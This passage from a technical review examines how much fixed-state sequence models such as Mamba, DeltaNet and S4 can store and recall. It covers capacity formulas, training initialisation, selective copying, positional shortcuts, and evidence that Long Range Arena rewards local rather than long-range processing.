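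All the pairs lie on top of one another in the same table, so no pair has a place of its own. The method works because lists of random numbers barely overlap, which keeps the residues small, and because some residues are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. With $N_f$ pairs in the table, the typical size of the noise is $\sqrt{N_f / ND}$, against a score of 1 for the right answer. But the right answer has to beat every wrong one, and among $V$ candidates the largest noise score is about $\sqrt{2 \ln V}$ times the typical size. The probability of a correct answer is then roughly

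$$p \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $x$.

The formula predicts the results of Lindqvist and Orvieto's large recall test surprisingly well. A state of 131,072 numbers and 4,096 pairs give 32 numbers per pair, and the square root of 32 is 5.66. For a vocabulary of 32,000, the second term is 4.56. The difference is 1.10, so the predicted accuracy is $\Phi(1.10)$, or about 86%. DeltaNet scored 84% and plain linear attention 74%. The agreement may be partly luck, since Koren and colleagues derived the formula for a simplified Mamba with one head, and Lindqvist and Orvieto used designs with eight heads.

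The formula also accounts for the smooth decline in accuracy. It gives about 29% at 16 numbers per pair and nearly 100% at 64. Koren and colleagues tested hundreds of combinations of width and state size, and accuracy followed the predicted curve. The full version of Mamba followed a similar curve, with a constant they fitted to the data, and handled about twice as many pairs. They trained each combination several times and kept the best result, which a typical training run would not match, because they wanted to know whether a solution existed and not how often training found it.

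The formula doesn't include the precision of the numbers. Interference between the stored pairs limits recall, and extra digits don't reduce it. This explains the large gap between the measurements and the counting bound. Koren and colleagues describe their result as essentially optimal because the memory their model needs and the counting bound both grow in proportion to $N_f \log V$. They are right about the growth, but their description leaves out the constant factor. A programmer could pack two 15-bit tokens into one 32-bit number, whereas these models use more than 30 numbers per token.

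Their formula describes typical lists. To guarantee a correct answer for every list, including those whose residues all point the same way, their construction needs a state that grows with the square of the number of pairs.

Storage capacity adds up across layers, at least in the simplified model, where Koren and colleagues found that accuracy depended only on the number of layers multiplied by the state size. The language models of Lindqvist and Orvieto had 20 layers of 131,072 numbers each. If every layer did nothing but store, at 36 numbers per item, the models would have room for about 73,000 random associations. That was enough for their training windows of 4,096 tokens, but it would not be enough to recall everything in a random text of several hundred thousand tokens.

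### When training is the obstacle

All six designs in the table of copying scores had the same state size, yet Kimi Delta Attention copied about half as many tokens as plain linear attention, which is a clue to what goes wrong in training. Lindqvist and Orvieto examined its decay factors, which determine how much of the state survives each new token, and found that 43.7% of its channels lost half their content in less than one token. Channel-wise gated linear attention had the same fault in 30.7% of its channels. Nearly all the other channels in both models kept almost everything for the whole length of the string.

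So these models copied with only part of their state. Kimi Delta Attention had about 72 usable channels out of 128 in each head (56%) and copied 53% as many tokens as linear attention. Channel-wise gated linear attention had 70% of its channels usable and copied 73% as many tokens. The lost channels are enough to explain nearly all of the shortfall, but Lindqvist and Orvieto examined only one trained model of each design.

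Switching the decay off after training doesn't repair the damage. It cut Kimi Delta Attention's accuracy from 48.5% to 0.4%, presumably because its other weights had adapted to the fast-forgetting channels. It made no difference to the designs with one decay factor per head, which had learned to forget almost nothing.

*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* ranks the designs differently, with gated linear attention and DeltaNet above plain linear attention for recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave every design the same surrounding layer, including a short convolution that mixes each token with the three before it. This may have removed an advantage that the newer designs usually have.

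Two years earlier, Trockman and colleagues had suspected that Mamba's poor copying was a training problem. When a Mamba model failed to copy 50-letter strings, they noticed that its layers used only recent input. The same model did learn to write the 50 letters in reverse order. Both tasks require storing the same information, so a lack of memory can't explain why the model learned only one of them.

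Their remedy was to change the initial weights, a method they call mimetic initialisation. The main change sets the decay so that the state forgets almost nothing at first, which makes the layer close to linear attention. Another makes the weights that write to the state resemble those that read from it, so that a query matches the related key from the start. They tried all sixteen combinations of the four changes. In the original Mamba, only the change to the decay made a significant difference. In its successor, Mamba-2, the changes reinforced one another, and many training runs reached 100%.

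With the new starting weights, a four-layer Mamba learned to copy in a few hundred training steps, compared with the tens of thousands that Jelassi and colleagues had reported, and did reasonably well on strings twice as long as those it was trained on. For Mamba-2, a state size of 32 with the new weights did about as well as 512 with the default ones. The length that the model could handle grew in proportion to its state size with the new weights, but hardly grew with the default ones. A two-layer Mamba-2 with the new weights learned to copy strings of about 4,000 tokens, while the standard version had trouble with 1,000. On multi-query associative recall, the limit rose from about 900 tokens to 1,800 or more.

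Trockman and colleagues also found some of this structure in a Mamba model trained on ordinary text. A few of its layers, including layer 31, kept almost everything in memory and had matching read and write weights. A new, smaller model learned to copy much more easily when they initialised every layer with the weights of one such layer. Training on ordinary text can therefore push some layers towards copying, though most layers did little more than mix neighbouring tokens.

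Better starting weights did not fix length generalisation. Mamba with mimetic initialisation often copied strings of twice the training length but still failed on much longer ones, whereas the Hard-ALiBi transformer copied strings twenty times its training length. The transformer uses the same procedure for strings of any length, while a fixed-state model has to fit each additional token into a state that already holds all the others.

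## What does selective copying add, and can a model pass it by a shortcut?

A model can pass a plain copy task by working as a queue, without deciding what to remember. S4 and long convolutions can do this in principle, because they compute each output as a weighted sum of past inputs, with weights that depend only on how long ago each input arrived:

$$y_t = \sum_{j \ge 0} K_j\, x_{t-j}$$

In the copying memory problem, the model must output each symbol $T+10$ steps after reading it. A model with $K_{T+10} = 1$ and every other weight at zero does this perfectly.

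Selective copying rules out this solution by varying the gaps between the tokens. In the string "– – K – – – R – D –", the data tokens are at positions 3, 7 and 9. If the answers are due at positions 11, 12 and 13, the delays are 8, 5 and 4. The next string needs different delays, so no fixed set of weights works. Gu and Dao point out that turning the filler into zeros doesn't help, because the gaps are still there.

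Jing and others introduced selective copying before Mamba, under the name "the denoising task". Unitary networks, which solve plain copying perfectly, struggled with it.

### How a gate closes the gaps

A small example shows why the gaps matter to a fixed-state model. Suppose the state is two numbers, both starting at zero. At each step the model halves the first, quarters the second, and adds the new token's value to both. After reading 8 and then 4, the state is (8, 6). The model can recover both tokens because four times the difference between the numbers is 8, and subtracting the first number from twice the second gives 4.

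If one filler token, worth zero, comes between the 8 and the 4, the state becomes (6, 4.5), and the same calculation gives 6 and 3. The model cannot correct the error, because reading 6 and then 3 with no filler would have left the same state.

Mamba's selective layer avoids this by computing a step size $\Delta$ from the current token. The layer keeps a fraction $\exp(\Delta A)$ of its old state, where $A$ is negative, and the weight on the new input shrinks to zero with $\Delta$. If the layer learns to set $\Delta$ close to zero on filler, its state after the noisy string is nearly the same as if the model had received only the data tokens, leaving only plain copying to do.

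### Mamba's scores

Gu and Dao used sequences of 4,096 tokens, of which only 16 were data. The vocabulary had 16 symbols, one of them the filler, so the data carried about 63 bits, roughly twice as many as in the copying memory problem. They trained two-layer models for 400,000 steps. The models differed only in the layer that carries information along the sequence.

| Surrounding network | S4 layer | Hyena layer (a long convolution) | Mamba's selective layer |
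|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 18.3% | – | 97.0% |
| H3 (an earlier state-space design) | 57.0% | 30.1% | 99.7% |
| Mamba | 56.4% | 28.4% | 99.8% |

H3 and Mamba both contain multiplicative gates outside the state space layer, and other researchers had argued that such gates make a model sensitive to content. Adding the gates raised S4's score from 18% to about 57%, but the selective layer scored 97% without them. The gates act on each position separately, so they can't change the spacing between tokens. Because Gu and Dao changed one component at a time, the table is good evidence that the high score came from the selection mechanism.

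Selective copying isn't easy for every model whose weights depend on the input. In *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention*, Amin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a design that keeps several summaries of the past at different scales. On sequences of 1,024 tokens with 16 to copy, it scored 40.6%, and 54.8% once they let the weight on each summary depend more flexibly on the current token. They trained for only 30,000 steps, so some of the gap to Mamba may be due to training time.

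### Four bits over a million tokens

Mamba's perfect score at more than a million tokens came from the induction-head task, Gu and Dao's second test. A trigger token appears twice, and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. With a vocabulary of 16, that token carries four bits regardless of sequence length.

Mamba needed only two layers and 74,000 weights for this. The best of three two-layer transformers, with 137,000 weights and also trained on 256-token sequences, scored 99.6% at 512 tokens, 67.6% at 1,024 and 25.4% at 2,048. At 4,096 tokens all three were near the 6% expected from guessing, and beyond 16,384 they ran out of computer memory.

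Unlike a recurrent network that loses earlier tokens, the transformers still had an entry for the right token at every length they could run, but they no longer retrieved it. They failed at length generalisation, which depends heavily on positional encoding. Gu and Dao did not try the Hard-ALiBi encoding, which later performed very well on copying.

### Filler that looks like filler

Mamba can pass selective copying just by learning to keep its state unchanged whenever the token is the filler symbol. The filler is always the same symbol and never matters, so the gate doesn't have to compute how important each token is from its context.

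Newer benchmarks have kept this feature. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), a set of 16 small tasks for comparing architectures, mixes one repeated filler token into strings of 128 tokens at a rate of 30%. *CogScale* (Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut, 2026) marks the tokens to keep instead. This makes the filler more varied, but the marks still identify the tokens that matter.

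Even this easy form of selection separates some models. Bendi-Ouis and colleagues tested an echo state network, a recurrent network with random internal weights in which only the output weights are trained. At the lower difficulty, it copied plain strings without error but struggled with selective copying.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *KOSS*, made the filler harder to spot by adding distractors to Gu and Dao's settings. Distractors are tokens that resemble the data but don't belong in the answer. At the hardest level, where distractors amounted to 50% of the data tokens, Mamba scored 13.5%, S4 scored 17.2% and their own model scored 79.2%. Their model's gate depends on the difference between the current token and what the state predicts, so it can treat the same token differently in different contexts.

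Mamba and S4 may have stored much of the sequence and failed only to leave out the distractors, even though Mamba scored just 13.5%. The number of distractors is 50% of the number of data tokens, so 16 data tokens are mixed with eight distractors. A model that remembered all 24 tokens perfectly but couldn't tell the two kinds apart might write out the first 16. Its answer would be right only up to the first distractor, which on average comes after fewer than two data tokens, and every later token would be out of place. Counting chance matches, it would get about 17% of the tokens right.

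S4's score is even less informative, since S4 without gates scored only 18.3% with no distractors. The largest gap in the test is that Wang and colleagues don't explain what distinguishes a distractor from a data token. There must be some cue, or no model could reach 79%, and what the test measures depends on that cue.

### What the gate depends on

Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Gate Look?*, studied the same issue with simpler models. They built three versions of a simple layer, whose gate depended on the current token, the previous state, or both. They trained each version on induction heads and on selective copying. The induction-head sequences had 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024. In selective copying, the models had to pick out two or five tokens among 100 blanks, and an answer counted as correct only if every token was right. They also tested Mamba's selective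 layer without the rest of the network. Each score below is an average of three runs, for the better of two variants of each gate.

| The gate depends on | Induction heads | Copying 2 tokens | Copying 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.5% | 100% | 76.5% |
| Previous state | 83.6% | 99.7% | 27.5% |
| Both | 99.6% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Current token (Mamba's layer alone) | 2.0% | 100% | 64.8% |

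In selective copying, a model can decide whether to store a token by looking at that token alone. In the induction-head task, it also needs the previous token, because the token to store can be any token in the vocabulary and matters only because it comes right after the trigger.

Zattra and colleagues proved that, in layers whose state is a single number, a gate that depends on the state can solve the induction-head task for any vocabulary and any length. Their construction gives the trigger a huge positive value and every other token a negative one. Suppose the state starts at −10, the trigger is worth about 3.3 million, and the possible answers are −22 and −23. At −10 the gate is almost shut, but the trigger is so large that the small fraction that gets through lifts the state to about 138. There the gate is fully open, so the next token, say −23, overwrites the state. At −23 the gate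 is so nearly shut that even the second trigger shifts the state by less than 0.001, and the state stays near −23 to the end.

A gate that depends only on the current token fails with three symbols and five positions. Zattra and colleagues show that, for any such gate, a weighted average of the final states for one answer equals a weighted average of the final states for the other, so no cut-off can separate the two answers. The proof covers only states of one number, but experiments with eight numbers for each of 64 channels gave the same result.

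The full Mamba network solved the induction-head task in Gu and Dao's experiment, but its selective layer alone scores 2% here. The vocabularies and numbers of layers differ, but another likely reason for the gap is the short convolution before Mamba's selective layer, which mixes in the last few tokens and so lets the gate respond when the previous token was the trigger. Gu and Dao credit the selective layer with the result, but the convolution probably contributed.

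A gate that depends on the state is also slower to train, because each step normally has to wait for the one before. If the gate depends only on the input, a computer can process the whole sequence in parallel, and this speed was one of Mamba's main attractions. One workaround for state-dependent gates, from Wang and colleagues, is to cut the sequence into segments and give the gate an updated state only between them.

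### Learning where the answers usually are

Models can use position as a shortcut even in tests of content. In *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (2025), You, Tang and colleagues trained a 130-million-parameter Mamba on multi-query associative recall. In the standard version, all the key-value pairs come at the start of the input, followed by random tokens with the queries scattered among them. The researchers then moved the pairs to the end or scattered them throughout the input.

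| Position of the pairs in training | Tested at the start | Tested at the end | Tested scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.7% | 15.4% | 22.4% |
| End | 82.6% | 99.4% | 54.1% |
| Scattered | 90.8% | 78.1% | 81.0% |

A model trained with the pairs at the start had learned to store the beginning of the input. Pythia, a transformer of similar size, scored about 94% on both altered tests after the same training. It keeps an entry for every token, so it didn't have to learn which part of the input to store before the query arrived.

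In another test, every pair had the same key but a different value, so only position could determine the answer. Mamba models trained with pairs at the start mostly returned a value from the first quarter of the list, and those trained with pairs at the end returned one from the last quarter.

The model learned a rule that was right for its training data, so it would be harsh to call this a failure of memory. The tokens around the pairs were random too, so position may have been the best available sign of what to store. But the 99.7% score on the standard test alone isn't enough to tell whether the model learned that rule or a general ability to recall pairs, and the table shows that most of the score came from the rule.

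You et al. found a second shortcut in how Mamba matches keys. A model trained on one-token keys scored 99.9% when the keys had two tokens, which suggests that it used only the last token. They then tested a model trained on two-token keys on lists where every key ended in the same token, so that only the first token could identify a pair. Accuracy stayed above 90% with up to four pairs and fell sharply with more. In their main comparison, Mamba scored 66.0% on this test and Pythia scored 99.99%.

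A larger model didn't help much when the pairs were moved from the start to the end, with accuracy of 17.5% at 13.8 million parameters and 21.2% at 1.4 billion. Accuracy improved more when You and colleagues added a long convolution to the gate, so that it could respond to distant tokens as well as recent ones. On a harder task, with four-token keys, eight-token values and scattered pairs, accuracy rose from under 5% to 80.5%. The change helped less with the positional shortcut, and accuracy on pairs moved to the end rose only from 15.4% to 42.0%. On Wikipedia text it lowered perplexity from 40.46 to 38.92, a much smaller gain.

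Ordinary text has no filler symbol, so Mamba has to learn from next-token training what to keep. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) tested what it keeps by training a second network to rebuild the input from Mamba's state. The rebuilt text lost the most information on mathematical tokens, names of organisations and non-standard dialects of English. These tokens may be the hardest to predict and so take the most bits to store. Losing them still matters, because someone who asks a model about a company's accounts needs the names and numbers.

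### Hearing the question before or after the document

The rule in selective copying never changes, so the kind of token the model must return is fixed before it starts reading, but many questions about documents come after the text. Jelassi and colleagues show how much this order matters with lookup tasks that put the key either before or after the string.

Suppose the text is 1,000 random letters, and the key and the answer are five letters each. If the key comes first, the model has to carry at most the key and the answer, ten letters or about 47 bits, however long the text is. If the key comes last, the model's state has to hold all 1,000 letters, which is about 4,700 bits.

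The fixed-state models handled strings longer than those in training only when the key came first. Then they beat the transformers that used ALiBi or no positional encoding, and only the Hard-ALiBi transformer kept up with them. Jelassi and colleagues suspect that the other encodings made it harder to match a key far back. With the key last, the transformers lost only a little accuracy on strings of up to 100 tokens.

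The key-first result is also evidence against the idea that Mamba can't select by context. In that task, whether a letter matters depends on a key that the model read much earlier, and Mamba handled it perfectly. Depth is a plausible explanation. A gate depends only on its own layer's input, but the second layer's input is the first layer's output, which already reflects the first layer's state. A gate in a later layer can therefore respond to earlier context. Zattra and colleagues tested single layers, and Wang and colleagues' models had only two layers.

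A fixed-state model handles the key-first task the way a person can read a long report when they already know the question. If they want to know the budget, they can skim until the word comes up, note the figure and keep checking for a revision. If they get the question only after closing the report, they need to have remembered every figure in it, unless they can open it again, as softmax attention in effect does.

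The same applies when a user pastes a document into a prompt. Putting the question above the document lets a fixed-state model filter as it reads. But a follow-up question comes after the document, when the model has already discarded whatever seemed irrelevant to the first question, so it would have to read the document again.

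## Does Long Range Arena measure long-range memory?

In copy and lookup tasks, a model must reproduce tokens it has read. In Long Range Arena (LRA), a benchmark from 2020, it reads about 1,000 to 16,000 elements and outputs a single label, such as "positive" or "negative". For several years researchers treated a high LRA score as the main evidence that a design could handle long inputs, and much of the early reputation of state-space models came from their LRA results. Later experiments showed that on some of the tasks a model can almost match the best scores while reading only a few words at a time.

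### The six tasks

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020), in *Long Range Arena*, assembled six classification tasks.

| Task | What the model reads | Correct answer | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | A nested expression such as `[MAX 2 [MIN 7 4] 1]` | Its value, a digit from 0 to 9 (here 4) | Up to 2,000 |
| Text | A film review, one letter at a time | Whether the review is positive or negative | 4,000 |
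| Retrieval | Two research papers, one letter at a time | Whether one cites the other | 2 × 4,000 |
| Image | A small grey photograph, pixel by pixel and row by row | Which of ten things it shows, such as a ship | 1,024 |
| Pathfinder | A 32 × 32 picture of dashed curves with two marked points | Whether a curve connects the points | 1,024 |
| Path-X | The same kind of picture at 128 × 128 | The same | 16,384 |

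Random guessing would average about 37% accuracy across the six tasks. In the Retrieval task, the model must compress each paper into one vector before a small classifier compares the two, so it can't use the text of one paper while processing the other.

Text and Retrieval are long only because the models read them one letter at a time. Four thousand letters of English are about 700 words, which a language model would normally read as fewer than 1,000 tokens. Tay and colleagues chose single letters to simulate longer inputs, and noted that models without pretraining scored in the high 80s on the same reviews when reading whole words but only in the mid 60s when reading letters. Much of the difficulty therefore came from assembling letters into words, which depends on neighboring letters.

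### Why the benchmark excludes pretraining

Tay and colleagues built LRA to compare "efficient" transformers, which reduce the computing resources softmax attention needs by approximating it or restricting which tokens can attend to each other. Researchers had tested these designs on different tasks, sometimes starting from models pretrained on large text collections, so a good score could come from the design or from the pretraining. In LRA, every model therefore starts from random weights, without pretraining, and learns only from the task's labelled examples. This also kept the benchmark affordable for researchers without a large company's hardware. Tay and colleagues fixed the models' sizes and training settings too, and warned that tuning could change the ranking.

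Tay and colleagues also tried to show that the tasks require distant information. In their best transformer for each task, they measured the average distance between a token and the tokens it attended to, weighted by attention. They called this the required attention span, and it was high on every task. But a transformer may attend to distant tokens that it doesn't need. An attention layer that spread its weight evenly over the whole input would have a span of about a third of the input's length without having identified any relevant tokens. Tay and colleagues acknowledged that a better model might manage with shorter ranges.

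### How S4's score became proof of long-range ability

The standard transformer averaged 54.39% on five of the tasks in 2020. On the sixth, Path-X, neither it nor any of the ten alternatives learned anything. Later papers quote an average of 53.66%, which counts Path-X as 50%, the score from random guessing.

A year later, *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) reported that the model S4 beat all earlier results on every LRA task and solved Path-X. A revised S4 averages 86.09% across the tasks. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) introduced S5, a related model that averages 87.4% and scores 98.5% on Path-X.

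The natural conclusion was that S4 could connect distant parts of an input and transformers could not. This was more convincing because S4 came out of a mathematical theory of long-range dependencies. Researchers developed many of its successors on the same benchmark, and *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (Coser, Zollo and colleagues, 2026) traces Mamba back to this work.

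A transformer keeps an entry for every element it reads, so its low scores on Long Range Arena couldn't be due to forgetting. Pretrained transformers were also doing well on tasks that seem to need long-range connections, such as summarising text.

### Pretraining on the benchmark's own data

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, suspected the training procedure. Before training the model on the labels, they hid some elements of the task's own training inputs (half the pixels of a picture, 15% of the letters in a text or 10% of a ListOps expression) and trained it to fill them in. In another version, the model learns to predict the next element. They called this self-pretraining, and it still used no outside data.

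The tests covered transformers of the sizes used in 2020, and then larger ones with rotary position encoding. The table's self-pretraining scores are for the version with hidden elements.

| Model | Average | Text | Retrieval | ListOps | Image | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2020 size | 53.66 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 36.37 | 42.44 | 71.40 | guessing |
| The same, self-pretrained | 81.34 | 89.27 | 88.64 | 59.75 | 74.22 | 88.45 | 87.73 |
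| Larger rotary transformer | 74.28 | 79.08 | 82.31 | 47.90 | 75.04 | 76.64 | 84.72 |
| The same, self-pretrained | 86.21 | 91.02 | 91.57 | 61.49 | 86.04 | 94.16 | 92.98 |
| S4 | 86.09 | 86.82 | 90.90 | 59.60 | 88.65 | 94.20 | 96.35 |
| S4, self-pretrained | 86.75 | 90.34 | 88.74 | 61.25 | 89.36 | 94.92 | 96.94 |

The 2020-size transformer averaged 81.81% with next-element prediction. Self-pretraining takes extra computation, but Amos and colleagues found large gains even when they gave the models trained from scratch the same amount of computation.

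The larger rotary transformer closed nearly two thirds of the gap to S4 before any pretraining. Much of the gap that researchers had attributed to long-range ability therefore came from the size, position encoding and tuning of the 2020 models.

Self-pretraining helped S4 most on PathX-256, a version of the path task with 65,536 pixels, raising its accuracy from 67.82% to 87.11%. Running the transformers at that length was computationally infeasible, so S4 kept a practical advantage on very long inputs. Even on the shorter Path-X, Amos and colleagues had to cut the transformers' input into blocks of 4,096 pixels, each of which could attend only to itself and its neighbours.

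In a study of what transformers learn from self-pretraining, Coser and colleagues first trained transformers from scratch with the attention weights frozen at their random starting values. Freezing left accuracy unchanged on ListOps (40%), Text (65%) and Retrieval (78%), raised it from 50% to 54% on Image, and lowered it only on Pathfinder, from 67% to 50%, which is chance. So on the other four tasks, training the attention on labels alone had not helped. The long attention spans that Tay and colleagues measured may partly reflect attention that training had not improved.

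Coser and colleagues studied a one-layer model on artificial data and found that self-pretraining taught its attention to favour nearby positions. If the same is true of the full benchmark, the 2020 transformers mainly lacked the ability to attend to nearby positions, which one would not expect a long-range test to depend on.

### Seeing eight letters in each direction

Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, measured how far a model needs to see. They trained convolutional networks, in which each layer combines only a fixed number of neighbouring elements, called the kernel size. With kernel size $K$ and $N$ layers, each position receives information from at most

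$$N \times \lfloor K/2 \rfloor$$

elements on either side.

For the film reviews, the network had four layers and kernels as small as 5. With a kernel of 5, each position's output depends on 4 × 2 = 8 characters on either side, or 17 in all, which is enough to cover "a waste of time" but not most sentences. The network averages its outputs over all positions before picking a label, so it can tally favourable and unfavourable phrases without connecting the beginning of the review to the end. It scored 88.96% with a kernel of 5 and 90.61% with a kernel of 7. MEGA, which combines attention with a moving average and had the highest average on the benchmark, scored 90.43%.

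Miralles-González and colleagues conclude that small convolutions come fairly close to the best results on every task, based on each score as a percentage of MEGA's. But guessing already scores 50% on a yes-or-no task, so a fairer measure there is the share of MEGA's gain over guessing that the network with small convolutions achieves.

| Task | Reach on each side | Limited network | MEGA | Guessing | Share of MEGA's gain |
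|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 8 letters | 90.32% | 91.25% | 50% | 98% |
| Text | 8 letters | 88.96% | 90.43% | 50% | 96% |
| Image | 180 pixels | 83.62% | 90.44% | 10% | 92% |
| ListOps | 90 tokens | 52.93% | 63.14% | 36% | 62% |
| Pathfinder | 180 pixels | 72.28% | 96.01% | 50% | 48% |

Their conclusion clearly holds for the two text tasks. It holds less well for Image, where a reach of 12 pixels gives only 46.63% accuracy and a reach of 180 covers more than five rows of the picture in each direction. It is wrong for ListOps and Pathfinder. On Pathfinder, every network with a reach of 90 pixels (under three rows) or less did little better than guessing. The Pathfinder networks also used a sparser kind of convolution than those for the other tasks, which may explain some of their shortfall.

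The 36% figure for guessing on ListOps comes from the distribution of answers. If the outermost operation is MAX, the answer is usually 9, and if it is MIN, the answer is usually 0. Miralles-González and colleagues calculated that a model that always answers 0, or always 9, gets about 17% right, and a model that uses only the outermost operation gets about 36%. The 2020 scores fall into two groups at almost exactly these levels. The standard transformer scored 36.37%, which is what a model would get from the first operation alone.

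Even the best models don't really solve ListOps. Miralles-González and colleagues examined a transformer that scored about 63% and found that it still guessed at random when the outermost operation was a sum modulo 10, the one operation whose answers are evenly distributed. The remaining ten-point gap between the limited network and MEGA could be due to distant tokens or to a kind of calculation that convolutions do badly. Doubling the limited network's reach from 90 to 180 tokens did not improve its score.

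The experiment left out Path-X, the task that made S4 famous, for lack of computing resources, so it doesn't show how much context a model needs to solve that task.

They also raised a rotary transformer's average on the five other tasks from 64.98% to 85.69% without a separate pretraining stage. They altered the training images, shuffled the numbers inside ListOps expressions, added easier Pathfinder pictures, and had the model fill in hidden letters while it learned the text labels. MEGA gained nothing from these methods, which suggests that its built-in preferences already provided the benefit of extra data.

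### Smoothness and locality

Two years earlier, Zimerman and Wolf (2023), in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*, had given softmax attention two properties that S4 and its relatives share. For locality, they multiplied each match score by a factor that shrinks exponentially with distance. For smoothness, they replaced each attention weight with an average of the weights around it. Neither change adds trainable weights, but together they raised the transformer's average on the five shorter tasks from 54.39% to 73.99%.

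Each change also helped on its own. On four of the tasks, with the input cut into blocks of 128 elements, a transformer with ALiBi averaged 56.47%. It averaged 63.16% with the paper's locality factor instead, 66.00% with smoothing alone and 68.52% with both.

Zimerman and Wolf explain that favouring nearby elements can help on long-range tasks because a stack of layers can build distant connections out of many short ones. They also found that accuracy dropped significantly on Image, Text, ListOps and Pathfinder as they narrowed the model's attention window, which a defender of the benchmark could cite as evidence that distance matters.

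The size of the drop depends heavily on the task, though. With attention confined to separate blocks of 128 elements, their model scored 79.11% on Text, compared with 79.28% when it could attend to the whole input. On Retrieval it lost less than two points, but on Pathfinder it fell from 81.62% to 54.61%, close to guessing. This agrees with the results for convolutions, although the two groups used different models.

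Two groups of researchers disagree about why plain transformers need this help, but neither explanation involves memory. Zimerman and Wolf blame overfitting, because large transformers reach nearly 100% accuracy when their training data include the validation set, which shows they can represent the answers. Coser and colleagues found that transformers trained from scratch also fit their own training data worse than self-pretrained ones, which suggests they have difficulty learning from labels.

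### From LRA text to real documents

If the text tasks reward local reading, a model's score on them should be a poor predictor of how it handles a long document. Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks* with eight kinds of efficient attention. They tuned each one on ListOps, Text and Retrieval, and the average scores ranged from 59.3% to 61.7%. They then pretrained larger models with the same kinds of attention on books, news, stories and Wikipedia, and trained them further on real document tasks.

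Two models that scored almost the same on LRA differed greatly on TriviaQA, where the model must find the answer to a question in a long document. One, in which each token mainly attends to its own block of text and half of each neighbouring block, averaged 61.4% on LRA. The other, Performer, which approximates softmax attention, averaged 61.0%. On TriviaQA, the block model gave exactly the right answer 68.1% of the time and Performer 24.5%. On classifying news articles as politically extreme or not, the two were again almost equal, at 95.0% and 94.9%.

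Xiong and colleagues concluded that gains on the LRA text tasks often do not transfer to pretrained models. Their experiments used models from 2022 that read at most 4,096 tokens, and later work has tested much larger language models on much longer texts. The classification result fits the convolution experiments, since a model can often label a text from short phrases, while answering a question requires finding one particular passage.

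### Mamba does well on language and badly on LRA

Mamba is a strong language model and solves selective copying almost perfectly, but it does badly on LRA. *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (Yu and Erichson, NeurIPS 2025) lists Mamba's average score as 66.59%, almost 20 points below S4's. On Path-X, Mamba scores 67.32% and S4 scores 96.35%.

Yu and Erichson give three reasons. One is that Mamba shares many weights across its channels (the parallel streams of numbers in each layer), whereas S4 gives each channel its own weights. When they made S4D, a simplified S4, share weights across channels in the same way, its accuracy on the image task fell from about 88% to below 80%.

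Another reason is the gate that makes Mamba good at selective copying. It lets the current input set how fast the model forgets, which suits language, where a few words carry most of the meaning. In a photograph, there is little reason to forget everything because of one pixel's shade. Yu and Erichson proved that as one input grows larger, either that input or everything before it loses almost all influence on the output. They also trained small models to report the size of the first value in sequences that were zero except at the first and last positions. Mamba's layer failed when the first value was small and the last one large, because the last input erased the memory of the first. S4D handled all the cases. Most versions of Mamba keep their inputs within a limited range, which reduces this problem in practice.

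The third reason is unstable training. A single training step sometimes reduced an accurate Mamba model to chance accuracy. Yu and Erichson showed in a simplified model that the gradients of Mamba's gate grow relative to those of S4D as the input gets longer.

The repaired version of Mamba splits the channels into blocks with separate gates and adds to each channel a term that doesn't depend on the input. It also uses complex numbers, which let the state oscillate as well as decay. It averages 87.71% on LRA, a gain of 21 points, but in a preliminary test it predicted text only about as well as ordinary Mamba.

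The three reasons may not be the whole explanation, since none of them concerns complex numbers. On the image task, one configuration of the repaired model scored 87.19%. Removing the added term cut this to 81.54%, and replacing the complex numbers with real ones cut it to 53.81%. The oscillation that complex numbers allow might help a model line up pixels that are exactly one row, or 32 steps, apart, but Yu and Erichson did not test this.

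Skill with language doesn't lead to high LRA scores either. Amos and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, a small transformer pretrained on a large text collection, on the LRA tasks. It averaged 68.04%, compared with 62.76% for the same architecture trained from random weights. Even on the film reviews, it scored 83.41%, while the transformer pretrained only on those reviews scored 91.02%.

Mamba is probably weak on fewer tasks than its average suggests. Yu and Erichson list it at 72.14% on Retrieval. *Naju* (2026) introduces another state-space model and compares it with Mamba and Mamba-2 under the same training procedure. All three scored about the same on Retrieval, with the best at 91.1%. Mamba's average over five tasks was still only 69.6%, so it must have averaged about 57% on ListOps, Image and Pathfinder.

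*Shared Phase and Retention Control for Efficient Adaptive Spectral Recurrence* (2026) tested Mamba-3, a newer version of Mamba, and reports a much lower score on Retrieval, 56.97%, along with 31.73% on Image. Even a GRU beat it on all four tasks in the comparison. The text models had only 5,000 training updates, and the best of them scored just 67% on Retrieval. Scores for related models on Retrieval can range from 57% to about 90%, so a difference of a few points between two papers means little.

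### What a high LRA score can still show

The path tasks are the best evidence that Long Range Arena measures long-range memory. On Pathfinder, accuracy falls sharply when a convolution has a short reach or when attention is confined to small blocks, and a transformer with frozen random attention performs at chance. Miralles-González and colleagues consider Pathfinder the task least open to local shortcuts, and they recommend such synthetic tasks for future benchmarks. A model that solves Path-X from labels alone has learned to combine evidence across thousands of steps, and S4 solved it at a time when no transformer could.

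Even Path-X requires little storage. A program that reads the picture row by row only has to remember, for each curve that crosses the last few rows read, which other curves it has joined and whether it has reached a marked point. Copying the same picture would require the program to keep all 16,384 pixels. Like the copying memory problem, Path-X therefore tests retention rather than capacity, though the model also has to update what it retains.

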